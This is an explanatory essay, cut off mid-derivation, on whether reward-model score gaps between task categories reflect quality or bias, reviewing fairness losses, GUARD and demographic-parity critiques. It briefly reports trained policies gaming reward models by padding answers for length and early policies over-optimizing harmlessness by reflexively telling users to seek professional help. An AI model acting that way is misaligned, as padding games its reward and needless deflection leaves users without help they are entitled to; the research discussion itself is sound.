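# When reward differences between task categories reflect quality and when they reflect bias

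## How reward scores are learned, compared and used

A reward model is a language model that developers train on human judgments. Given a prompt and a response, it returns a score that estimates how much people would like the response. Companies that build chat assistants use these scores to pick answers, filter training data and train the assistants. Average scores often differ between kinds of task, between long and short answers, and between groups of people. Researchers disagree about what these differences mean and whether to remove them.

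HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences that the AI company Anthropic published in 2022, gives a simple example. People asked an assistant for help in one part of the dataset and tried to get it to do harm in the other. In *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary reward model on both parts and averaged its scores. The last column shows the margin, which is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one.

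| Part of the data | Preferred response | Rejected response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | −1.39 | −2.26 | 0.87 |
| Harmless | −4.15 | −5.23 | 1.08 |

In both parts, the preferred response scores higher on average, and the model ranks it above the rejected one about equally often (74.4 percent of the time in the helpful part, 73.2 percent in the harmless part). But scores in the helpful part are almost three points higher overall, so rejected responses there outscore, on average, preferred responses in the harmless part.

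Ouyang and colleagues call this unfair. They argue that if developers use such scores as a reward or to select training data, the assistant will become more helpful but neglect harmlessness.

The gap could also reflect a real difference in quality. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that in the helpful conversations, people chose the more helpful of two responses and continued from it. In the red-teaming conversations, they continued from the more harmful one, so those conversations drifted toward worse behavior while the helpful ones drifted toward better. The responses also came from different models. About 74,000 of the 118,000 helpful comparisons come from rounds with improved versions of the assistant, compared with 2,000 of the 44,000 red-teaming comparisons. A perfect scorer might well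 score the red-teaming data lower, but the averages don't show whether the difference would be three points.

A reward gap between task categories may also mean nothing, because the reward model was never trained to compare responses to different prompts. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likens a single reward scale across domains to a single rating system for chess, Go and poker. Bai and colleagues write that their scores "are not directly meaningful" and work with differences instead. Ouyang and colleagues want the reward distributions of different domains to match, but they too acknowledge that absolute rewards from different domains are "generally incomparable". A single gap could result partly from quality, partly from bias and partly from accident.

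### Learning from preference pairs

Reward models learn from preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt, with one marked as preferred. For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chatted with the assistant and chose between two replies at each turn. In the red-teaming part, they chose the more harmful reply, so the other one counts as preferred. Workers could also rate the strength of their preference. Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight. The labels are noisy (Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63 percent of the time), but the dataset remains popular. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) reports more than 28,000 downloads a month and more than 501 public reward models trained on it.

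To build the model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small output layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into a single number. They then fit that number to the pairs with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

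$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a margin of 1 gives 73 percent, and a margin of 3 gives 95 percent. The average margins in the HH-RLHF table, 0.87 and 1.08, correspond to about 70 and 75 percent.

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the choice people made. With $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

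$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3 and 3.05 when it trails by 3, so pairs scored in the wrong order change the model's weights the most. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The same is true of a prompt offset, an amount added to the scores of all responses to one prompt, even if it differs from prompt to prompt. This is the basis for the view that score levels have no meaning across prompts.

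Some reward models instead learn from absolute ratings, such as helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. An arbitrary offset in their scores would increase the training error.

### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of reward scores is to choose among several answers to one prompt. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A prompt offset doesn't affect the choice, because it changes every answer's score by the same amount.

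Developers also use reward scores to filter datasets. In rejection sampling, they generate many responses to many prompts, keep the highest-scoring ones and train the language model further on those. Lambert describes two rules for selecting responses. Developers can keep the best response to each prompt, or pool all the responses and keep the best overall. In his example, five prompts have four responses each, and the best responses to the five prompts score 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The first rule keeps these five responses. The second keeps the top five overall, which drops the fifth prompt and includes two responses to the third, whose second-best response scores 0.7.

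Adding 0.3 to all four scores for the fifth prompt leaves its responses in the same order, so the first rule makes the same choices as before. Under the second rule, the fifth prompt goes from no selected responses to two, the first prompt no longer has any, and the third loses its runner-up. The second rule therefore produces different training data, even though no preference pair could reveal the change in scores.

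Developers who test a reward model only within prompts will miss differences in score levels between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) make this point in *Poolwise* about the common benchmarks, which check whether a model correctly ranks responses to the same prompt. They tested pooled selection directly and found that raw score levels carry some information about human ratings, which is evidence that score differences between task categories reflect real differences in quality.

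The remaining use is reinforcement learning. The language model in training, the policy, writes responses to a large set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

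where the second term penalizes the policy $\pi$ for drifting away from the model it started as, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

In reinforcement learning, a policy has to answer the prompts it gets, so it cannot raise its reward by swapping a red-teaming prompt for a cooking question. An offset shared by every response to a prompt therefore adds a constant to the objective and leaves the best policy unchanged, although it can add noise to training if the algorithm estimates the average reward for that prompt badly. Differences between the scores for one prompt do matter, because they have to outweigh the penalty for drift. Ouyang and colleagues worry that a policy trained on unequal scores will favor the high-scoring type of data, but this worry is much stronger for pooled filtering than for reinforcement learning.

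Policies do become lopsided in practice, sometimes in the other direction. Early on, Bai and colleagues got policies that told users to seek professional help at any sign of displeasure. They think the policies had over-optimized for harmlessness, because a flat refusal is easy to learn and probably enough for a very good score on a red-teaming prompt, while being helpful takes skill. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem. Their explanation depends on how easily a policy can raise its score within each category and doesn't involve the category's average score. They used the raw score as the reward because earlier work had, and they admit that there is "no good reason" to do so.

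By 2026 reward models share this job with other scorers. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists automatic checks of mathematics and code, as well as rubrics, whose criteria a language model grades one by one. Some training runs use more than one kind of scorer. According to Lambert, the last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, combined checkable rewards for reasoning problems with preference reward models for general use. In such a run, a difference in reward between mathematics and conversation may only reflect the different scoring methods.

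### Three things called a category gap

A reward gap between kinds of prompt, such as coding and safety, falls under the HH-RLHF case. Every response to a coding prompt belongs to the coding category, so responses from the two categories are never alternatives for the same prompt.

Reward gaps between kinds of response to the same prompt affect training because those responses compete. If a reward model adds half a point for length alone, the longer of two equally good answers always wins, and a policy will learn to pad. Comparing the average score of all long answers in a dataset with that of all short ones mixes this gap with differences between prompts, because some prompts call for longer answers than others. The comparison of scores across lengths in Ouyang and colleagues mixes the two in this way.

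Reward gaps between groups of people take several forms, and the groups can be the people who ask. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) treats researchers in eight fields, from physics to quantitative finance, as occupational groups. Each prompt asks for the abstract of a paper with a given title, and the reward model scores the real abstract. Because each group has its own prompts, the gap between groups is a gap between kinds of prompt, each associated with a group of people.

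The groups may instead be the people a text describes. Bai and colleagues took sentences about 76 occupations, such as "The CEO was a lady", and scored them with the gendered word swapped. The gendered word is in the response, and the gap in scores works like the one for length. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt itself asks whether Alice or Bob is better at maths.

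Finally, the groups may be the people whose preferences the developers collected. For HH-RLHF, roughly twenty crowdworkers supplied about 80 percent of the data at one stage. If their tastes differ from other people's, the reward model may rank answers to the same prompt in an order that others would reject. A table of average scores would not reveal this, because every score in it depends on the same people's judgments.

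| Gap between | Choosing among answers to one prompt | Filtering across prompts | Training a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of prompt | No effect | Can change what stays | Little effect from levels; spreads matter |
| Kinds of response to one prompt | Can change the winner | Can change what stays | Can change what the policy learns |
| People who ask | No effect | Can change what stays | Little effect from levels; spreads matter |
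| People described in the response | Can change the winner | Can change what stays | Can change what the policy learns |
| People who supplied the preferences | Can change the winner | Can change what stays | Can change what the policy learns |

### Equal averages, equal spreads, equal margins

Reward parity is the requirement that scores have the same distribution in every category. If $G$ is the category of a prompt and response, then for any two categories $g$ and $h$ and any threshold $t$,

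$$P\big(r(x,y) \le t \mid G = g\big) = P\big(r(x,y) \le t \mid G = h\big).$$

A second version puts the margin in place of the score. Demographic parity is an older idea from research on fairness in machine learning. It requires a decision or score $\hat{Y}$ to be statistically independent of membership in a group $A$:

$$P\big(\hat{Y} \le t \mid A = a\big) = P\big(\hat{Y} \le t \mid A = b\big).$$

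These are mathematically the same condition. Reward parity extends it from groups of people to kinds of text, where the original reasons for it may or may not apply.

Researchers usually test something weaker than the full condition, and their tests differ. Song and colleagues require equal average scores, within a tolerance, and their definition assumes that true quality is equal across groups. Choi and colleagues apply demographic parity to the probability that the model ranks the human-preferred response higher. That probability depends only on the margin between the two responses' scores, so a reward model could pass their test even if two groups' average scores were ten points apart. Their conditional version requires parity only among cases that are alike in some legitimate factor. For example, an educational chatbot's advice may depend on a user's age but not on gender.

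In the HH-RLHF table, the categories' average scores differ by about 2.9 points, but their margins differ by only 0.2. Whether the reward model treats the categories equally therefore depends on whether equality means equal averages or equal margins. Centering, which subtracts each category's average from its scores, would remove the gap in averages and leave the gap in margins unchanged.

Two task categories can have the same average reward but different spreads. Suppose both have bell-shaped scores, but the standard deviation is twice as large in one as in the other. A cutoff two of the narrower category's standard deviations above the shared average keeps about 2 percent of that category and 16 percent of the wider one. The wider category would therefore be overrepresented in the filtered data.

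The spread of scores also depends on what else was in the training data. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 small reward models on the helpful part of HH-RLHF, the harmless part or both. Models trained on both gave scores closer to zero than the specialized models did, even when they still made the right choice. Bai and colleagues had similarly found that much larger models trained on the mixture were slightly under-confident, with score margins that implied lower accuracy than the models achieved. The same response can thus get a more or less extreme score with no change in its quality.

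Ouyang and colleagues object to unequal score levels, but their proposed remedy, which treats rewards as a resource to share out, measures the fairness of the reward margins.

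## The case for equal reward distributions

Training makes a language model produce more of whatever the reward model scores highly, whether or not people would like it. Researchers have found several features that raise scores without improving answers, especially length, and usually correct for them one at a time, for example by penalizing long answers. Ouyang and colleagues object that such fixes don't transfer from one bias to another, and that few people have worked on gaps between task categories. They see length bias, category bias and social bias as one problem, an uneven distribution of rewards, and they want one method that reduces all three without needing labels for any of them.

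A defender of parity can also argue that the preference data doesn't justify a reward gap between categories, because labelers only compared answers to the same prompt. On that view, equal distributions are the default, and anyone who wants to keep a gap has to show that it reflects a difference in quality.

### Rewards as a resource to share out

Resource allocation is the study of how to divide something limited, such as the capacity of a computer network, among the people who want it. Let $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ be the amounts that $n$ recipients get. The usual problem is to maximize total utility $U(\mathbf{a})$ while keeping fairness $F(\mathbf{a})$ above some minimum and the sum of the amounts within the supply. Ouyang and colleagues treat rewards as the resource. They define utility as how well the rewards reflect human preferences, and fairness as how consistent the distribution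 of rewards is across the data.

They set three conditions on the fairness measure:

- It is continuous, so a small change in the amounts makes only a small change in fairness.
- It ignores scale. Multiplying every amount by the same positive number leaves fairness where it was: $F(t\mathbf{a}) = F(\mathbf{a})$ for $t > 0$.
- With two recipients, it rises as their shares get closer to equal.

Because rewards never run out and the measure ignores scale, they drop the limit on supply. For the measure itself they use a formula that Tian Lan and colleagues published in 2010 for computer networks. With $s_i$ for the share of the total that recipient $i$ gets, it is

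$$f_\tau(\mathbf{a}) = \operatorname{sign}(1-\tau)\,\Big(\sum_i s_i^{\,1-\tau}\Big)^{1/\tau}, \qquad s_i = \frac{a_i}{a_1 + \dots + a_n}.$$

The constant $\tau$ selects one measure from a family. Setting $\tau = -1$ gives $n$ times an older measure, Jain's index:

$$J(\mathbf{a}) = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i a_i^2}.$$

*A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation* (Jain, Chiu and Hawe, 1984) introduced the index, which lies between $1/n$ and 1. In the paper's example, someone has $20 to divide among 100 people and gives $2 each to ten of them. The index is then 0.10, the fraction of people who got anything.

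Ouyang and colleagues apply the measure to margins, treating each preference pair as a recipient and its margin as the amount $a_i$ it receives. For two pairs with margins of 1 and 1, the index is $2^2/(2 \times 2) = 1$. With margins of 3 and 0.5, it is $3.5^2/(2 \times 9.25) \approx 0.66$.

Because the fairness measure is built on margins, it can't penalize a difference in score levels, so the remedy doesn't address the complaint about those levels. Adding 2.9 points to every score in the harmless part of HH-RLHF would nearly close the gap between the categories without changing any margin or the fairness measure. Margins are still the natural thing to measure, since they are all that training on pairs determines.

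Equal margins can also make a reward model's predictions less accurate. In the Bradley-Terry model, a margin represents how strongly people prefer one answer. Margins of 3 and 0.5 mean that about 95 percent of people would choose the better answer in the first pair and 62 percent in the second. If those are the true percentages, the uneven margins are correct, and a reward model that gives both pairs a margin of 1 predicts 73 percent for each, which is too low for the first and too high for the second. Because the method has no category labels, it pushes margins toward equality within categories as well as between them. It treats a clear preference between two recipes and a near tie between two others as an unfair allocation.

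In work on resource allocation, Jain, Chiu and Hawe address this by separating the choice of what to equalize from the measurement of equality. They describe cases where equal raw amounts would be the wrong target. People who send data over long distances might reasonably expect less throughput, and when users ask for different amounts, one can compare the fraction of their demand that each user receives. For preference data, the closest equivalent to demand is the true strength of the preference. An index of margins relative to that strength would give the pair at 3 and 0.5 the maximum score.

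Negative margins are also a problem. Jain, Chiu and Hawe require amounts of zero or more, but a margin is negative whenever the reward model ranks a pair in the wrong order, which happens for about a quarter of the pairs in HH-RLHF. Two margins of −1 get a perfect index of 1 even though both rankings are wrong. For $\tau = 0.5$, one of the settings Ouyang and colleagues tried, the formula takes the square root of each share, and a negative share has no real square root. They give no rule for negative margins.

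### Two losses and a doubtful sign

Ouyang and colleagues combine utility and fairness in two ways. The utility is the average of $\log\sigma(a_i)$, which is the ordinary training objective. The additive version, Fairness Regularization, has the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{add}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log\sigma(a_i) - \alpha F(\mathbf{a}),$$

and the multiplicative version, Fairness Coefficient, has

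$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mult}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log\sigma(a_i)\cdot F(\mathbf{a})^{\gamma}.$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the fairness term. Ouyang and colleagues typically use $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$.

The additive loss works as described, falling as fairness increases. The multiplicative loss, as printed, rises instead. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so the utility is negative and the minus sign makes it positive. Multiplying it by a larger $F^{0.5}$ increases the loss, so training would push fairness down. In the two example pairs, $F$ is 2 for the even margins and about 1.32 for the uneven ones, so the even margins get the larger multiplier.

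| Margins | Ordinary loss | Additive, α = 0.1 | Multiplicative, γ = 0.5 | Multiplicative, γ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.313 | 0.113 | 0.443 | 0.222 |
| 3 and 0.5 | 0.261 | 0.129 | 0.301 | 0.227 |

The ordinary loss is lower for the uneven margins. The additive version is lower for the even ones, as intended. The multiplicative version with the published exponent favors the uneven margins more strongly than the ordinary loss, and would need a negative exponent to favor the even ones. Perhaps the code uses a different sign from the formula, in which case the error is only in the published formula. If the code follows the formula, every improvement from the multiplicative version came from a loss that favors uneven margins, and the fairness explanation fails for half of the experiments.

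### Accuracy, selection and trained policies

Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models with all three losses on HH-RLHF. They tested the models on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher. The table gives the percentage of correct rankings.

| Reward model | RewardBench | HH-RLHF helpful | HH-RLHF harmless |
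|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.11 | 74.38 | 73.23 |
| Additive | 78.38 | 73.49 | 73.62 |
| Multiplicative | 77.50 | 74.30 | 73.62 |

The averages barely change, which supports the claim that the method sacrifices little performance, although the multiplicative model drops from 57.0 to 53.3 on RewardBench's hard chat questions. Under both fairness losses, the plotted reward distributions for the helpful and harmless parts overlap more, as do those for answers of under 50 tokens and answers of 300 or more. On CrowS-Pairs, which pairs a more stereotypical sentence with a less stereotypical one, the ordinary model tends to score the more stereotypical sentence higher, and the two fairness models show a smaller difference.

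Neither loss contains score levels, so the closer overlap between categories must be a side effect. All scores come from the same weights, so a penalty on uneven margins can shift levels too, but the method doesn't determine the direction. The levels shifted a great deal on HH-RLHF, where the ordinary model's scores run from roughly −12 to 2 and the additive model's from roughly −2 to 10, with almost the same accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues give average scores only for the ordinary model, so it is unclear how large the remaining category gap is and whether it would stay small in a second training run.

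They also report that fair rewards help with data selection. They had the language model LLaMA3-SFT generate up to 64 samples and used each reward model to choose among them. They measured the results on AlpacaEval2, a benchmark where a judge model compares a system's answers with those of a reference system. At the same number of samples, the fairness models chose better answers than the ordinary one, and they needed fewer samples to reach the same win rate.

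AlpacaEval2 needs one answer to every prompt, so the reward model must have picked the best of several answers to the same prompt. Prompt offsets don't affect that choice, though category gaps would matter in the pooled filtering that the phrase "data selection" suggests. The experiment shows that the fairness losses improved rankings within prompts, but it can't test parity across categories. To test that, Ouyang and colleagues would have had to pool answers from helpful and harmless prompts, apply one cutoff, and compare the quality of what each reward model kept.

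The remaining experiments train policies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits a policy to preference pairs without a separate reward model. The policy has an implied reward, $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, which is high when the policy is more likely to write a response than the model it started from. Ouyang and colleagues put the margins of this implied reward into their two losses and trained on two general preference datasets, UltraFeedback and SHP. One of their baselines, R-DPO, adds a length penalty to DPO. The table gives two AlpacaEval2 win rates in percent, the first adjusted for answer length and the second raw.

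| Base model | Method | AlpacaEval2, adjusted | AlpacaEval2, raw | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | DPO | 16.71 | 14.23 | 6.46 |
| LLaMA3 | R-DPO | 20.87 | 11.16 | 6.48 |
| LLaMA3 | DPO, additive | 20.48 | 15.74 | 6.70 |
| LLaMA3 | DPO, multiplicative | 21.10 | 16.96 | 6.58 |
| Qwen2.5 | DPO | 18.93 | 13.18 | 6.59 |
| Qwen2.5 | R-DPO | 19.95 | 10.15 | 7.05 |
| Qwen2.5 | DPO, additive | 21.05 | 15.25 | 7.24 |
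| Qwen2.5 | DPO, multiplicative | 19.72 | 14.53 | 7.00 |

The best evidence for the method is that both fairness versions beat plain DPO on every measure, with both base models. A simple length penalty achieves about the same adjusted win rate but a much lower raw one. When Ouyang and colleagues sampled repeatedly from the trained policies and kept the best answers, the fairness policies again beat plain DPO, and their answers were shorter, so part of the gain may come from less padding.

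These results are harder to connect to the original worry that an assistant trained on unequal rewards will become helpful but neglect harmlessness. The policies didn't train on HH-RLHF, and both AlpacaEval2 and MT-Bench measure general helpfulness. A penalty on uneven margins also stops training from widening the margins of easy pairs while hard pairs stay misranked. That could improve a policy even if all its data came from one category.

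Two further tests vary the fairness term. With LLaMA3 and the additive loss, five values of $\tau$ from −5 to 10 all gave adjusted win rates between 19.7 and 20.5 percent, well above the 16.7 percent for plain DPO. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this result to the three conditions that every member of the family satisfies. In the second test, they fixed $\tau = -1$ and raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.15. Performance on both benchmarks improved at first and then declined, which they attribute to too much emphasis on fairness compromising utility. One would expect this decline if some of the inequality between margins carries real information about preferences. It also seems to conflict with their appendix, which calls fairness and utility "inherently independent and non-conflicting" goals for a reward model. That claim is true of score levels, which can move without changing any ranking within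 a prompt, but not of the margins in their loss.

### When a rejected answer beats a preferred one

One objection to equal reward distributions is that the rejected answer to one prompt might be better than the preferred answer to another. Ouyang and colleagues respond in their appendix, starting with a single prompt that has four responses. If a dataset pairs the best response with the second best and the third best with the worst, the second best is rejected and the third best is preferred. They agree that the second best should still score higher, and say this fits their aim of utility, which requires better responses to get higher rewards. They say fairness concerns samples from different domains, where they want matching distributions only to avoid problems when developers use the scores for rejection sampling or reinforcement learning.

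This reply weakens the case for equal distributions considerably. If scores from different domains can't be compared, it isn't a mistake for a rejected cooking answer to outscore a preferred response to a red-teaming prompt, because the scores don't contradict any fact. If they can be compared, the four-response example applies across prompts too, and the higher score might be right.

The remaining argument for equal distributions is practical. Developers pool scores from different domains and keep the data above a cutoff. If the score levels of the categories are arbitrary, the mix of data that passes is arbitrary too, and equal distributions would at least keep each category in proportion to its share of the pool. This is a sensible default for a developer who knows nothing about the relative quality of the categories. But it amounts to a quota, which the developer could also get by keeping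 the top tenth of each category, without changing the reward model.

### GUARD and scores independent of category

*GUARD*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, applies parity to the scores themselves. It starts from harm categories that experts have defined and minimizes the mutual information between the category and the reward score. Mutual information measures how much one learns about one variable from the other. For a score $R$ and a category $G$, it is

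$$I(R;G) = \sum_g \int p(r,g)\,\log\frac{p(r,g)}{p(r)\,p(g)}\,dr.$$

The mutual information between category and score is zero exactly when the scores have the same distribution in every category, so driving it to zero gives full reward parity. Suppose two categories are equally large and a reward model gives only high and low scores. If 80 percent of responses in one category and 40 percent in the other score high, the mutual information is about 0.12 bits. If 60 percent score high in both, it is zero. Unlike the losses of Ouyang and colleagues, this objective penalizes a gap in score levels between categories. It also penalizes unequal spreads, which centering would leave in place.

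*GUARD* pursues the objective with adversarial training. One network is trained to detect the category, and the reward model is trained to make that detection fail while still fitting the preferences. During reinforcement learning, the policy also receives a bonus for novel behavior, intended to keep its outputs diverse.

The argument for equal reward distributions is more about reliability than justice. A reward model that has learned to associate certain categories with low scores may be relying on a correlation in its training data that may not hold when the mix of prompts changes. A companion paper, *Idea: Fairness Constraints as Reliability Guarantees for RLHF Reward Models*, argues that independence from sensitive categories should be a basic reliability principle for reward models. This is probably the most attractive form of the case for parity, because it doesn't assume that a category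 of tasks, such as cooking questions, is owed a fair share of reward.

*GUARD* reports almost no bias on CrowS-Pairs and on StereoSet, another test of stereotypes, and a smaller disparity on HH-RLHF after reinforcement learning. The method also worked with the 19 categories of PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. These results show that adversarial training can make scores less dependent on category. But the training is designed to reduce that dependence, so its success can't show that the dependence was an error. If responses about one kind of harm really are worse on average than responses about another, accurate scores will contain information about the category, and the training will remove some of it. The reported gains in calibration and in stability when the data change would be better evidence for the reliability argument, since a model could fail those tests and still have equal distributions.

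The downside depends on which part of the reward's dependence on category the training removes. When the categories are kinds of prompt, equalizing their average scores doesn't change how responses to the same prompt are ranked. Equalizing the spreads as well stretches or shrinks the margins between responses, which loses information about how strong the preferences are. The companion paper lists other open problems, including categories without sharp boundaries, how policies exploit reward models, and the difficulty of adversarial training at larger scale.

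*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) applies the same tool to features such as length. It maximizes the information that the model's preference prediction carries about the responses, minus $\lambda$ times the information it carries about the unwanted feature. Exact mutual information is too hard to compute for long texts, so the method uses bounds that a network can estimate. The method targets the prediction of which answer wins, and a bias toward length changes that prediction. Independence is easier to defend here than for prompt categories, although a longer answer can also be a better one.

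### Mistaking the type of prompt for a cause

The reliability argument assumes that reward models pick up false associations with the type of prompt, and *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) provides some evidence that they do. The paper treats preference data like the results of a medical study, with the prompt and its two responses as the treatment and the person's choice as the outcome. A reward model should predict what people would choose if one feature of the text changed and the rest stayed the same. When two features nearly always occur together in the training data, the model can attribute the effect of one to the other.

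Kobalczyk and van der Schaar first show this with UltraFeedback, where responses are rated for truthfulness and instruction-following. They made up a reward that gives instruction-following three times the weight of truthfulness, and trained reward models on datasets in which the two ratings were more or less correlated. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new examples of the same kind fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 percent, but accuracy on examples where the two features conflicted fell from 64.5 to 57.8 percent. Testing on an ordinary test set would have missed most of this second drop. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63.

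Prompt categories can bias a reward model because people who write different kinds of prompts may also prefer different kinds of answers. A medical expert is more likely than a layperson to ask about a rare disease, and also more likely to enjoy an answer full of jargon. Without information about the user, a reward model may learn to favor jargon in answers to questions about rare diseases. In HH-RLHF, the type of prompt likewise coincides with the standard of judgment, so a model can attribute differences in reward to the type when the standard causes them.

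To measure the effect, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version of HH-RLHF with added synthetic labels, in which both parts have judgments of helpfulness and of harmlessness. They could then vary $\rho$, the probability that a prompt's type matches the objective of the person judging it. At $\rho = 1$ the two always match, as in the original dataset, and at $\rho = 0.5$ they are unrelated. They compared three reward models, all of which receive the objective as an input:

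- The base model reads the objective along with the text.
- The multihead model first turns the text into an internal representation and then scores it with a separate output layer for each objective.
- The adversarial model adds a network that learns to predict the objective from the representation, while the rest of the model trains to make that prediction fail.

In the adversarial model, the objective stands in for the type of prompt, for which the training data have no label. With $\mathcal{L}_R$ for the ordinary preference loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ for the extra network's prediction error, training seeks

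$$\min_{\text{reward model}}\;\max_{\text{adversary}}\;\mathcal{L}_R - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

The important test uses mismatched examples, such as a red-teaming prompt judged for helpfulness. Every model was more accurate on these examples when trained with a lower $\rho$. The multihead model clearly beat the base model, and the adversarial model did better still, especially when $\rho$ was high but below 1. Removing information about the type of prompt can therefore make a reward model more accurate, which supports one part of the parity program.

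However, this supports something narrower than equal distributions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar remove prompt type from the representation and judge the result by accuracy against labels. They don't require scores to have the same distribution for both types, so a model that passed their test could still give one type lower scores because the responses to those prompts were worse.

They also argue against removing all information about the prompt. A reward model could ignore the task type if the type only added a prompt offset, but they argue that this is rarely the case. For example, people want a summary to be more concise than a story, so a model has to use the task type to score an answer's length. An adversary that erased the difference between the two tasks would make the rankings worse.

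At $\rho = 1$, all three models scored just below 55 percent on mismatched examples, close to guessing. When each type of prompt always appears with the same objective, adversarial training has no examples it can use to separate the two. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore expect more from collecting different data than from changing the model. For HH-RLHF, that would mean asking people to judge replies to red-teaming prompts for helpfulness and replies to ordinary requests for harmlessness.

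## The case against demographic parity when groups differ

Reward parity uses the same formula as demographic parity, so objections to demographic parity are also relevant to reward parity. Researchers on fairness in machine learning developed those objections for decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a place at university. A bank using demographic parity would have to approve the same percentage of applicants from every group. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) attributes demographic parity's appeal to the idea of a world in which decisions don't depend on sensitive attributes such as race or gender.

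Critics object that a bank can satisfy demographic parity while choosing carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among those from another. They also object that when repayment rates differ between groups, a bank would violate parity even if it approved everyone who would repay and no one else.

### Equal shares, unequal care

Suppose 100 people from the north of a city and 100 from the south apply for loans. Of the northerners, 60 would repay, and of the southerners, 30 would. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the property the bank wants to predict, so the base rates here are 60 and 30 percent. The bank approves 45 applicants from each group. It studies the northerners' files and lends only to people who will repay, but it picks the southerners at random, so on average only 13 or 14 of the 45 repay. Demographic parity holds exactly, and it would still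 hold if the 45 approved southerners included all 30 who would repay.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a decision-maker who deliberately picks unqualified members of a group in order to build a case against the group later. It also mentions a milder version in hiring, where firms interview enough minority candidates to satisfy auditors but take less care to invite the best ones. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) points out that this can also happen without malice, because a model's predictions for a group will be poor if there is little training data about it.

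Dwork and colleagues give two more examples. Suppose one culture steers its most talented students toward engineering and another steers them toward finance. An employer who looks for economics graduates in both can hire equal shares of each group and still miss the most talented people in the first. An advertiser can also show an ad to two groups equally often, but choose people likely to want the product in one group and people unlikely to want it in the other.

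Their alternative is to treat similar people similarly. It needs a measure $d(x,y)$ of how different two people are for the task at hand, and it requires that

$$D\big(M(x), M(y)\big) \le d(x,y),$$

where $M(x)$ gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes for person $x$ and $D$ is the distance between two sets of probabilities. If two applicants differ by 0.1, their chances of a loan can differ by at most 10 percentage points. Equal shares then follow only if the groups are similar to begin with. The hard part, as Dwork and colleagues acknowledge, is to get the measure $d$. For reward scores it would be an agreed measure of how far apart two responses are in quality, which is what the reward model is supposed to learn in the first place.

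Reward parity has the same weakness. A reward model that ranked coding answers accurately but scored red-teaming answers at random would satisfy parity as long as both sets of scores had the same distribution.

### Base rates and unavoidable errors

Now suppose the bank knows exactly who will repay. It would lend to 60 northerners and 30 southerners and make no mistakes, but demographic parity doesn't allow this. If the bank has to approve 45 from each group, it must turn away at least 15 northerners who would repay and lend to at least 15 southerners who would not. Any other shared approval rate would only change the mix of these mistakes or add to them.

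| Approved in each group | Fewest errors, north | Fewest errors, south | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| 45% | 15% | 15% | 30% |
| 60% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 70% | 10% | 40% | 50% |

The sum never falls below 30 percent, the gap between the base rates. To see why, write $p_a$ for the base rate in group $a$ and $s$ for the share the bank approves in every group. Let $m_a$ be the share of the group that the bank wrongly rejects and $w_a$ the share it wrongly approves. The approved share is the base rate minus the wrong rejections plus the wrong approvals, so $s = p_a - m_a + w_a$. The error rate is therefore

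$$e_a = m_a + w_a \;\ge\; |m_a - w_a| = |p_a - s|.$$

Adding the two groups gives

$$e_a + e_b \;\ge\; |p_a - s| + |s - p_b| \;\ge\; |p_a - p_b|.$$

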